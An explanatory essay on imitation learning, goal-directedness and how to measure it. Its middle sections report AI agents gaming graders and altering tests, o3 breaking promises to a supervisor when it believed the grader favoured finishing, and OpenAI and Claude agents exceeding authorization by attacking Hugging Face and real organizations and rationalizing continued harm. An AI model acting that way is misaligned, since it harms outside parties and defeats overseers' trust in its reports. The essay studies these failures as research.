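### Errors that build up when a classifier copies an expert

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to name Stockfish's preferred move directly, without scoring the alternatives. This is behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a system learns from an expert's examples. In a smaller experiment, the cloned player solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the version that scored moves. Even with equal amounts of data, the cloned player was about 250 rating points weaker. One likely reason is that its training data included the best move but not how bad the others were.

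Behavior cloning can also go wrong when all the training situations come from the expert's own performance. For example, a network might learn to steer a car from recordings of a good driver, which rarely show the car near the edge of the road. If a small error takes the car there, the network has few examples to draw on, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how serious this can become. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε in situations the expert encounters, and the task lasts T steps. The expected number of mistakes would be εT if mistakes didn't affect later situations, but can be as high as εT² if they do. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, εT is 1 and εT² is 100, so the second bound doesn't rule out a mistake at every step.

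A simple model in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows where the square comes from. If the error rate is ε per step, the probability that the first mistake happens at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). A system that never recovers gets that step and all later ones wrong, making T − t + 1 mistakes in a task of T steps. Over 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes is about 37 for a 1% error rate and about 4.9 for a 0.1% error rate. With independent errors, the 0.1% rate would give only 0.1 expected mistakes. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the 4.9 to about 18.8, nearly four times as many.

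In many tasks, mistakes do less damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uεT. In chess, u is small for a slightly inaccurate move and large for one that loses the queen.

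They also proposed a training method, DAgger, that lowers the error rate in those situations. The learner performs the task, the expert labels each situation it reached with the correct action, and the developers add these examples to the training data and retrain. Repeating this teaches the learner to recover from its own mistakes, but an expert has to be available throughout.

Many researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that plain behavior cloning was a poor choice for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this was too pessimistic. They started from the number of demonstrations, n, instead of an error rate per step, and analyzed the logarithmic penalty that most developers already use. Added up over a demonstration, this penalty measures how well the policy predicts the expert's entire sequence of actions. If the expert always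 acts the same way in the same situation, and the set of N policies that training can choose from includes the expert's, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cloned policy falls short of the expert by at most

8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward that the task offers. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. It can enter through R, which equals T if each step is worth up to 1, and through N, which can grow quickly with T if the policy has separate parameters for each step. Modern networks usually share their parameters across steps. In that case, a task twice as long needs about twice as many demonstrations, not four times as many.

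The older bound is still correct when only a policy's error rate on the expert's situations is known. The new result shows that the usual way of training gives a better guarantee than the error rate alone does. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policies did not get worse as the tasks got longer.

Despite this guarantee, the quadratic growth can return if the expert sometimes acts at random. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) that the shortfall can again grow with the length of the task if the network can't represent the expert's policy, even if it can represent another good one. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also suggest that errors build up mainly because the learner can't represent the expert's policy, and less because it has too few examples.

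Errors can accumulate much faster in physical control than in chess. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially with task length when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, and the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. This can happen even in systems where small disturbances would otherwise die out. For separate choices such as chess moves, the growth is at most polynomial. In practice, the effect also depends on the amount of data. In the robot tasks of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), accumulated errors played a major role only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations.

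These results qualify the earlier contrast between classifiers and agents. A classifier with a 1% error rate on X-rays makes about one error per 100 images. An agent with the same error rate could make one mistake or dozens over 100 actions, depending on how much its mistakes change the situations it faces next and whether it can recover.

### Training and architecture as evidence of goals

The DeepMind network is a transformer that, like the spam filter, learned from labeled examples. But a spam label describes a message, whereas each chess label describes how a move affects the chance of winning. Stockfish produced those labels by working through the consequences of moves. If the network reproduces them, adding a rule that selects the highest-scoring move creates a player that steers toward a win, even though the network's training never rewarded it for winning.

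Reinforcement learning is not a reliable sign either. AlphaZero learned through self-play, but without search its value network was about 300 points weaker than the DeepMind classifier. The labels "supervised" and "reinforcement learning" can also hide similarities in training. Leela's policy network learns to reproduce search results using the same kind of penalty as an ordinary classifier, and the version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from the searches of an earlier network.

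A network's architecture is weak evidence of whether a system is a narrow classifier or goal-directed. The DeepMind team used the same type of transformer to score moves, evaluate positions and copy Stockfish's moves, and most language models are transformers too. Finding look-ahead inside a network isn't conclusive either, since Leela's network sometimes computes a winning line and then plays a different move.

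Ruoss and colleagues note that a network trained on an engine's evaluations is unlikely to play much better than the engine, so this training method is less likely than self-play to produce unexpected abilities. The player can also choose only legal chess moves, so unlike Omohundro's chess robot, it cannot stop someone from turning it off.

The player's behavior is better evidence of whether it is goal-directed than its training is. If an opponent blocks an attack, the player scores the new position and finds another way to make progress, as a system pursuing a win would. If several moves lead to a win, it may keep switching between them without finishing the game. It is much less goal-directed in the second situation than in the first, even though it uses the same network and rule in both.

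## Language models that went from predicting text to acting

The chess network became a player when its developers added one rule for choosing moves. With language models, developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further on the results of what it writes, and then connect it to software that carries out its instructions. The type of network can stay the same throughout, but developers change how they score its output and what that output can affect.

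### Predicting text

Researchers call the words and word fragments that a language model predicts tokens, and a model's vocabulary typically holds tens of thousands of them or more. The first stage of training, called pretraining, minimizes the same kind of penalty as the spam filter's, averaged over a passage:

L = −(1/T) × [log p(x(1)) + log p(x(2) | x(1)) + … + log p(x(T) | x(1), …, x(T−1))]

where x(1) to x(T) are the tokens of the passage.

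During pretraining, the passage is fixed, like the spam filter's messages. Whatever the model predicts for the tenth token, it receives the real tenth token before predicting the eleventh. When someone uses the model to write, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and feeds the longer passage back in. The model's outputs then affect its later inputs, but pretraining never scored the model on those effects.

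Much of a language model's training text comes from people who were trying to achieve something. Suppose it includes many emails from salespeople trying to arrange meetings. To predict these emails well, the model has to learn how salespeople persuade, and it will then write persuasive emails when a user gives it the opening of one. Some researchers think that models that imitate people also acquire human drives, such as self-preservation.

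Imitating a goal-directed writer differs from pursuing the writer's goal. If a salesperson in the training text makes a clumsy offer and loses the client, the model is penalized least for predicting the clumsy offer. A system trained to book meetings would learn to avoid such offers.

### Rewarding results

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed text with the model's own writing. The model receives a task x, writes a response y and gets a reward r(x, y). Training tries to maximize

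J = E[r(x, y)]

which is the average reward over the developers' tasks and the responses that the model writes to them. In the simplest method, the direction of each update is

r(x, y) × ∇ log p(y | x)

where ∇ log p(y | x) is the change in the model's parameters that would most quickly make the response more likely. Pretraining makes the same kind of change to make the fixed text more likely. Here the text is the model's own, and the reward determines how strongly training reinforces it. In practice, developers usually compare each reward with an average, so that better responses become more likely and worse ones less likely. They often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

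The reward can come from people's approval. Raters compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model to predict which response a rater would prefer and use its prediction as the reward. This second model has no goal of its own, but its predictions become the target for another system. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. According to a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, the recent growth of this approach began with OpenAI's o1, which learned from math and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers have since extended it to a wider range of tasks.

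Approval and passed tests only approximate what developers want. Suppose that honest attempts at a hard programming task pass the tests 30% of the time, while code written only to satisfy the tests passes 90% of the time. A model that takes this shortcut in 5% of its attempts has an average reward of 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.33. If it always took the shortcut, its average would be 0.9, so training favors the shortcut unless someone notices and changes the reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. It results from a flawed reward, whereas the CoinRun agent learned the wrong rule from a correct one.

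### Acting in a loop

The third change can be made entirely in ordinary code, by adding a scaffold that gives the model tools such as a web browser and a file editor. The model generates an instruction, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the computing limit is reached. A single request can lead to hundreds of actions, which may change files, websites and what other agents do.

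In ordinary use, the model's parameters usually stay fixed, and nobody needs to score each action. But developers also run reinforcement learning inside these loops. They may give a reward only at the end, for instance if the finished software works, and training then reinforces the whole sequence of actions that led to that result. The score is the return R(t) from the inbox example, with the instructions the model issues as the actions.

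Agents of this kind have improved quickly at paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects and measured how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, compared with 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

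These scores measure an agent's ability but not its goals, because an agent trying to give the client a good product and one trying to win a grader's approval could deliver the same files.

### Evidence that training changes what models aim at

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, tried to separate these two aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one with the intended aim. The researchers compare this problem to the pneumonia classifier and CoinRun.

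Researchers could move the coin in CoinRun, whereas Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one thing, while another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI model responded, because the copies might have imitated that response. Both copies then did the same tasks.

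Let p1 be how often a copy does something when it believes that the grader wants it and the other party does not. Let p2 be how often the other copy does it, having learned the reverse. The researchers measured the difference in log odds:

Δ = log[p1 / (1 − p1)] − log[p2 / (1 − p2)]

A positive value means that the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents must describe conflicting preferences for the two parties. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style that the documents attributed to European law, because it had inferred that the leadership would want it to follow the law.

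The researchers first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned toward the grader, and the training shifted it toward users, but not enough to remove that lean.

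The researchers then applied the method to four stages of a single reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. They began with trivial coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Its choices changed much less when two of those other parties were in conflict with each other, which makes it unlikely that later versions were just more easily influenced by the documents.

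One task tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did.

| Stage of o3's training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
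| Late | 87% | 9% |

Early in training, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second. Late in training, they were nearly 70 times as high. The late version was also more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Training had therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward, rather than simply making it more willing to lie. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

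They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. Both models had learned to pass by altering the tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the training seems to have taught the models something broader than how to alter tests.

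The evidence for a trend during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The increase was smaller and less certain on more realistic coding exercises. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this type of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, which could mean that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model might only reflect a poor setup.

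If reward-seeking develops, varying the training tasks may not correct it. Varying the coin's position helped in CoinRun because the right and wrong rules then earned different rewards. But as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts the grader earns full reward however much the tasks vary.

More varied training may even favor reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

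A crude example shows why this might happen. Suppose that each update in an environment increases the weight of every strategy that works there by 1%. A trick that works in only one environment gains weight only from updates there, while reward-seeking gains weight from every update. If 2,000 updates are split evenly between two environments, reward-seeking gets 1,000 more updates than the trick, so its weight relative to the trick's grows by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. If they are split among ten environments, it gets 1,800 more, and the factor is about 60 million. If reward-seeking started out a million times rarer than the trick, it would still be rarer in the first case but about 60 times more common in the second.

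The same arithmetic would favor a model that tries to do what its developers intend, if the grader rewards this everywhere. Variety therefore works against narrow tricks, but which general strategy replaces them depends on how common each one is at the start and how often the grader rewards something the developers did not want.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a very difficult set of cybersecurity tasks. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

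The independent evaluator METR (2026) investigated the incident with Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. If OpenAI ran at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% of them used the message board.

The agents also organized themselves. According to Axios, the agent that created the board passed its work to a new agent with more resources when its computing budget was running low. The new agent then assigned jobs to others. Gaining resources and securing a successor to continue the work are instrumental subgoals of the kind Omohundro described, although these agents seem to have pursued them for a narrow purpose.

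That purpose was apparently to get a better score. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept cheats. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. At least one agent recognized the activity as malicious and refused to join in.

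In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI begins its lessons for alignment with reward hacking, which it calls a common problem in training and evaluations. Another lesson is that persistence is valuable but "can amplify misalignment". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening.

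The outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, was based on just six days at OpenAI's offices. Fortune reports that the company asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

Even so, this behavior is hard to explain as a habit, unlike that of the CoinRun agent that kept running to the right. When the scoring system did not accept their cheats, the agents looked for other ways to get credit, as a system steering toward a score would. This doesn't show that they had any goal beyond the test. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research doubts that such incidents reflect long-term scheming and thinks current models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval. Schoen also warns that a model with a lasting goal could look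 identical from the outside.

### Claude models that attacked real systems

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reported three of its own. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes how Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organizations during tests. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and withdrew part of its original explanation.

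In each test, a Claude model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Unlike the OpenAI agents, each model worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what it had done or to pursue anything beyond the exercise.

Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It later attributed the attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

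A simple rule helps to separate a wrong belief from recklessness. Suppose that a model continues whenever

b > p × h

where b is the value it places on completing the task, p is the probability it gives to the target being real, and h is the weight it gives to the harm if so. A model with a wrong belief has too low a p. A reckless model has too low an h compared with b. Either can produce the same attack, but they respond differently to new evidence. Evidence that the target is real should stop the first model, while the second may carry on.

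The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new software. Throughout the run, the model generally described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, they gave it stronger signs that the target was a real system. It then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in about 45%, roughly as often as before. Altering the evidence at an earlier point also made no clear difference to its actions. A wrong belief about the target therefore does not alone explain the model's behavior.

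When the researchers added a line stating unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original method of attack, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Recklessness alone therefore does not explain its behavior either. The model gave some weight to real harm, but it stopped only when it was nearly certain that the harm would be real.

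Pursuing the task also seems to have affected Mythos 5's beliefs. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the result of each action on its own, without the rest of the run. These copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognized such evidence only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. When the researchers paused the run just after the model committed to its plan and asked about real-world effects, it acknowledged them in up to about 88% of answers. Some 180 actions later, the figure was about 15%. In terms of the rule, the desire to finish seems to have lowered p, which partly explains why the model's belief was wrong.

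In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2% instead of stopping. Across similar cases, it backed away from its earlier admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

In the other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely, however, Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company. The company had the same name as the fictional target, and the model was able to reach it. The model assumed that the exercise covered this company and rarely questioned that assumption. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its mistaken belief that it had permission therefore explains much of its behavior, though it was reckless not to check.

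An internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model stopped its attack as soon as it realized its mistake, as expected if the wrong belief had caused the attack. But it continued the attack in most replays, so it may have stopped only by luck.

Neither explanation accounts for how quickly a reminder lost its effect. The researchers inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it had read, but in only 55% after it took one more step and 40% after three. If b, p and h were fixed, a few more steps should have made no difference. The pull of the task apparently depended on what the model had just been doing, and Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two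 incidents.

This also makes the model's statements a poor guide to its actions. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of a current model that talks to people, and seems to want to obey them, does not control the part that does the work. The gap between what Mythos 5 acknowledged and what it did fits that account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which a single system follows whatever is most prominent in its recent context.

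The replays are imperfect evidence. They began partway through, so some of the bad behavior may just have continued from earlier in the run. The researchers also relied on language models to classify many of the results. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning caused the problem. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some of its training runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and adding more training environments designed to teach good behavior reduced the rate. By contrast, Højmark and colleagues found that o3's sensitivity to the grader increased during training.

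The two companies' incidents may therefore need different remedies. Accurate information about what is real and what is permitted would probably have prevented some of the Claude attacks. It would do less to stop agents from attacking an outside company to improve their score, because METR's explanation of the Hugging Face incident does not depend on a mistaken belief.

Anthropic's newer models behave better, but not reliably. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, it is uncertain what they would do on a real system.

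## How researchers try to measure goal-directedness

A few incidents rarely show whether an agent pursues an outcome, or how strongly, so several groups have tried to measure goal-directedness under controlled conditions. Many start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance.

### The intentional stance

One of Dennett's examples was a chess computer. An opponent can predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and will play the best move it can find. Predicting the move from the physics of its circuits or from its program would take far too long. As *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains, the method is to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly.

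On this view, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming that goal helps predict what it does. For example, assuming that DeepMind's chess player has the goal of winning predicts most of its moves well, but not its drifting between several winning lines. Koch and colleagues used the same standard for their game-playing agents.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. They start with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. They then measure how much better they can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues high utility than by guessing at random.

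The prediction has to allow for mistakes, because an imperfect agent can still have a goal. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action a is

q(a) = e^(β × U(a)) / [e^(β × U(1)) + … + e^(β × U(n))]

where n is the number of available actions and U(a) is the expected utility of action a. The number β describes how reliably the system picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always chooses the best action. Of all the policies that achieve a given average utility, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it is the most random. It therefore assumes as little as possible about the system beyond how well it does.

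The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG = average of log q(a) − log(1/n)

where the average is over the actions the system really takes, and β has whatever value makes the score highest. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose that a mouse can go to some cheese, with utility 1, or to an empty box, with utility 0, and picks the cheese 90% of the time. The prediction fits best when q(cheese) is also 0.9, which requires β = log 9, or about 2.2. The score is then

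0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.37 nats

A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always picks the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result, since consistent avoidance is no more likely to be accidental than consistent pursuit.

For tasks with many steps, they use this algorithm:

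1. Start with a guess for β.
2. Work backward from the last step to find the value of each action in each state, assuming that later choices follow the same error-prone rule.
3. Turn these values into probabilities, as in the formula for q(a).
4. Compare the average utility of this model agent with that of the real system. Raise β if the real system does better, and lower it if it does worse.
5. Repeat until the two averages match, then add up the score over all the steps.

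If the utility function is unknown, a neural network can represent it, and the algorithm adjusts the network and β together. This search can miss the best-fitting goal, so it gives only a lower bound on goal-directedness.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent must get from the top left corner to the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row, and wind sometimes pushes it toward the cliff. They first tested agents that acted at random on some steps and optimally on the rest. When 10% of actions were random, the score for the true reward was 2.4. It fell to 0.20 at 50% and to almost zero at 70%.

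They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal, and tested an optimal agent each time.

| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best goal the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When a goal is easy to reach, many policies do well at it, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The last column stays high because the optimal agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal covering only those squares predicts its behavior better.

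The optimal agent scored 37.8 on the original task, but one that acted randomly 10% of the time scored only 2.4. This is probably because the formula assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas random actions are just as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. The score therefore depends on what kind of mistakes an agent makes as well as how many.

### Would a classifier score the same as the mouse?

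MacDermott and colleagues say that their framework covers classification. For example, a two-label classifier might be right 90% of the time, with the assumed goal of giving the right label. If the input always determines which label is right, the calculation is the same as for the mouse, and the classifier also scores 0.37. If the inputs were so ambiguous that no classifier could do better than 90%, it could score 0.69 with the same accuracy, because it would be following the optimal policy of always choosing the more likely label.

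A spam filter can therefore score as high as a mouse looking for cheese. This happens because "give the right label" is a goal about the classifier's own output. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score for some goal of this kind, such as doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. With their measure, researchers can leave a system's own actions out of the goal.

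A goal can also be about the world. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for outcomes it cannot affect, so an X-ray classifier scores zero for whether a patient has pneumonia. But if a hospital treats exactly the patients the classifier flags, the classifier's labels affect who gets the right treatment. The classifier then scores 0.37 for "patients get the right treatment" too, even though its training took no account of what happened to patients.

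Leaving out the system's own output is therefore not enough to distinguish a classifier from an agent. A classifier whose labels doctors use to treat patients can have the same score as an agent that aims to get patients treated. MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and here the evidence fits both systems equally well. To tell them apart, researchers must change the effects of the labels.

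### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a similar test. The paper defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese will learn to try going left.

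A second experiment tests whether the mouse values its position for its own sake. The researchers break the link between position and cheese, for instance by handing out cheese at random. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments correctly identifies every decision and goal among the variables studied, provided that, among other assumptions, agents choose optimally and can learn about each change.

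The test excludes systems that produce a useful result by accident. For example, a rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

Thermostats are a less clear case. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room got cold, so it fails the test. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually behaves the same way after training even if its actions have new effects, but retraining under the new conditions would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but usually not the finished policy.

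Likewise, if the hospital started treating the patients the X-ray classifier cleared instead of those it flagged, the classifier's labels would stay the same. Retraining it on the same images would not change them either. But if the developers penalized missed cases ten times as heavily as false alarms, training would produce a classifier that flags more patients. Training adapts the classifier to the penalty, after which the classifier no longer adapts. The inbox agent's training also adapts to events in the world, so if clients began to dislike urgent messages, further training would lead the agent to send fewer of them.

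A language model's parameters are also fixed after training, but the model can use new information in its prompt. If someone tells a language-model agent that the "save" command now deletes files, the agent may stop using the command. It could then pass the test without retraining, as a person would.

Kenton and colleagues also used their method to find a possible flaw in a safety proposal. Recommendation systems may push people toward extreme views, because people with such views click more predictably. The proposal was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks. But developers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If recommendations started to affect people's opinions differently, the model would change, and so would the system's recommendations. By this test, the system may still be trying to influence opinions.

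The result depends on which variables the researchers include. If they leave out the real goal, the method will identify the goal's immediate causes as the goal. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the test gives only a yes or no, and they found that it can give different answers for essentially the same system, depending on which variables the researchers treat as rules of the environment. MEG avoids these two problems, but it covers only the conditions in which researchers observed the system. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same behavior. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG after changing the environment might combine the strengths of both methods.

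### Ability and effort in language models

A system can do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. MEG does not separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do so with this formula:

GD = (R − R0) / (R* − R0)

R is the system's average result, R0 is the average result of acting at random, and R* is what the system would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. In an invented example, a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

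The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. The simplest task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm, and averaging four readings halves it to 0.4 cm.

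To estimate R*, the researchers first gave each model the separate task of finding one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers. For each one, they added errors of the same size to the blocks' true heights, chose the two blocks that looked tallest, and recorded the tower's true height.

In a second task, the models knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, they also had to build the towers, while 20% of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared. A fourth task combined all of this with the noisy measurements.

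Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have reached it. The clearest failure was that every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something than when finding the height was its only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

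The length of the conversation does not fully explain this. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when the models had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, but they still fell far short of what its measuring ability allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about each model, at least in this simple world. A model can also score high without doing a task perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on the third task, which no model did perfectly, because they used nearly all the ability they had. GPT-4o built towers very well when that was its only task, but did no better than the others on the full task, so its score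 was lower.

However, the score covers only the goal in the instructions. A model that stops measuring early may instead be pursuing a goal from its training, such as giving quick, short answers. The tested models are now several generations old, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before answering because these often made up the results of their own actions.

Researchers can also rate a goal by how stable it is. Lassiter and Bent describe the Functional Intentionality Test (2026), whose designers drew on American court decisions about intent. On its scale for purpose, a system at level 0 only reacts. At level 1 it can state a goal but is easily diverted, and at level 2 it keeps the goal within one conversation or over a short period. The levels are meant to help regulators decide which systems need closer control.

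### Goals and maps inside a model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a different way to separate ability from aims, by asking whether an agent's mistakes make sense given what it seems to believe. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b navigate fully visible grids of up to 15 by 15 squares.

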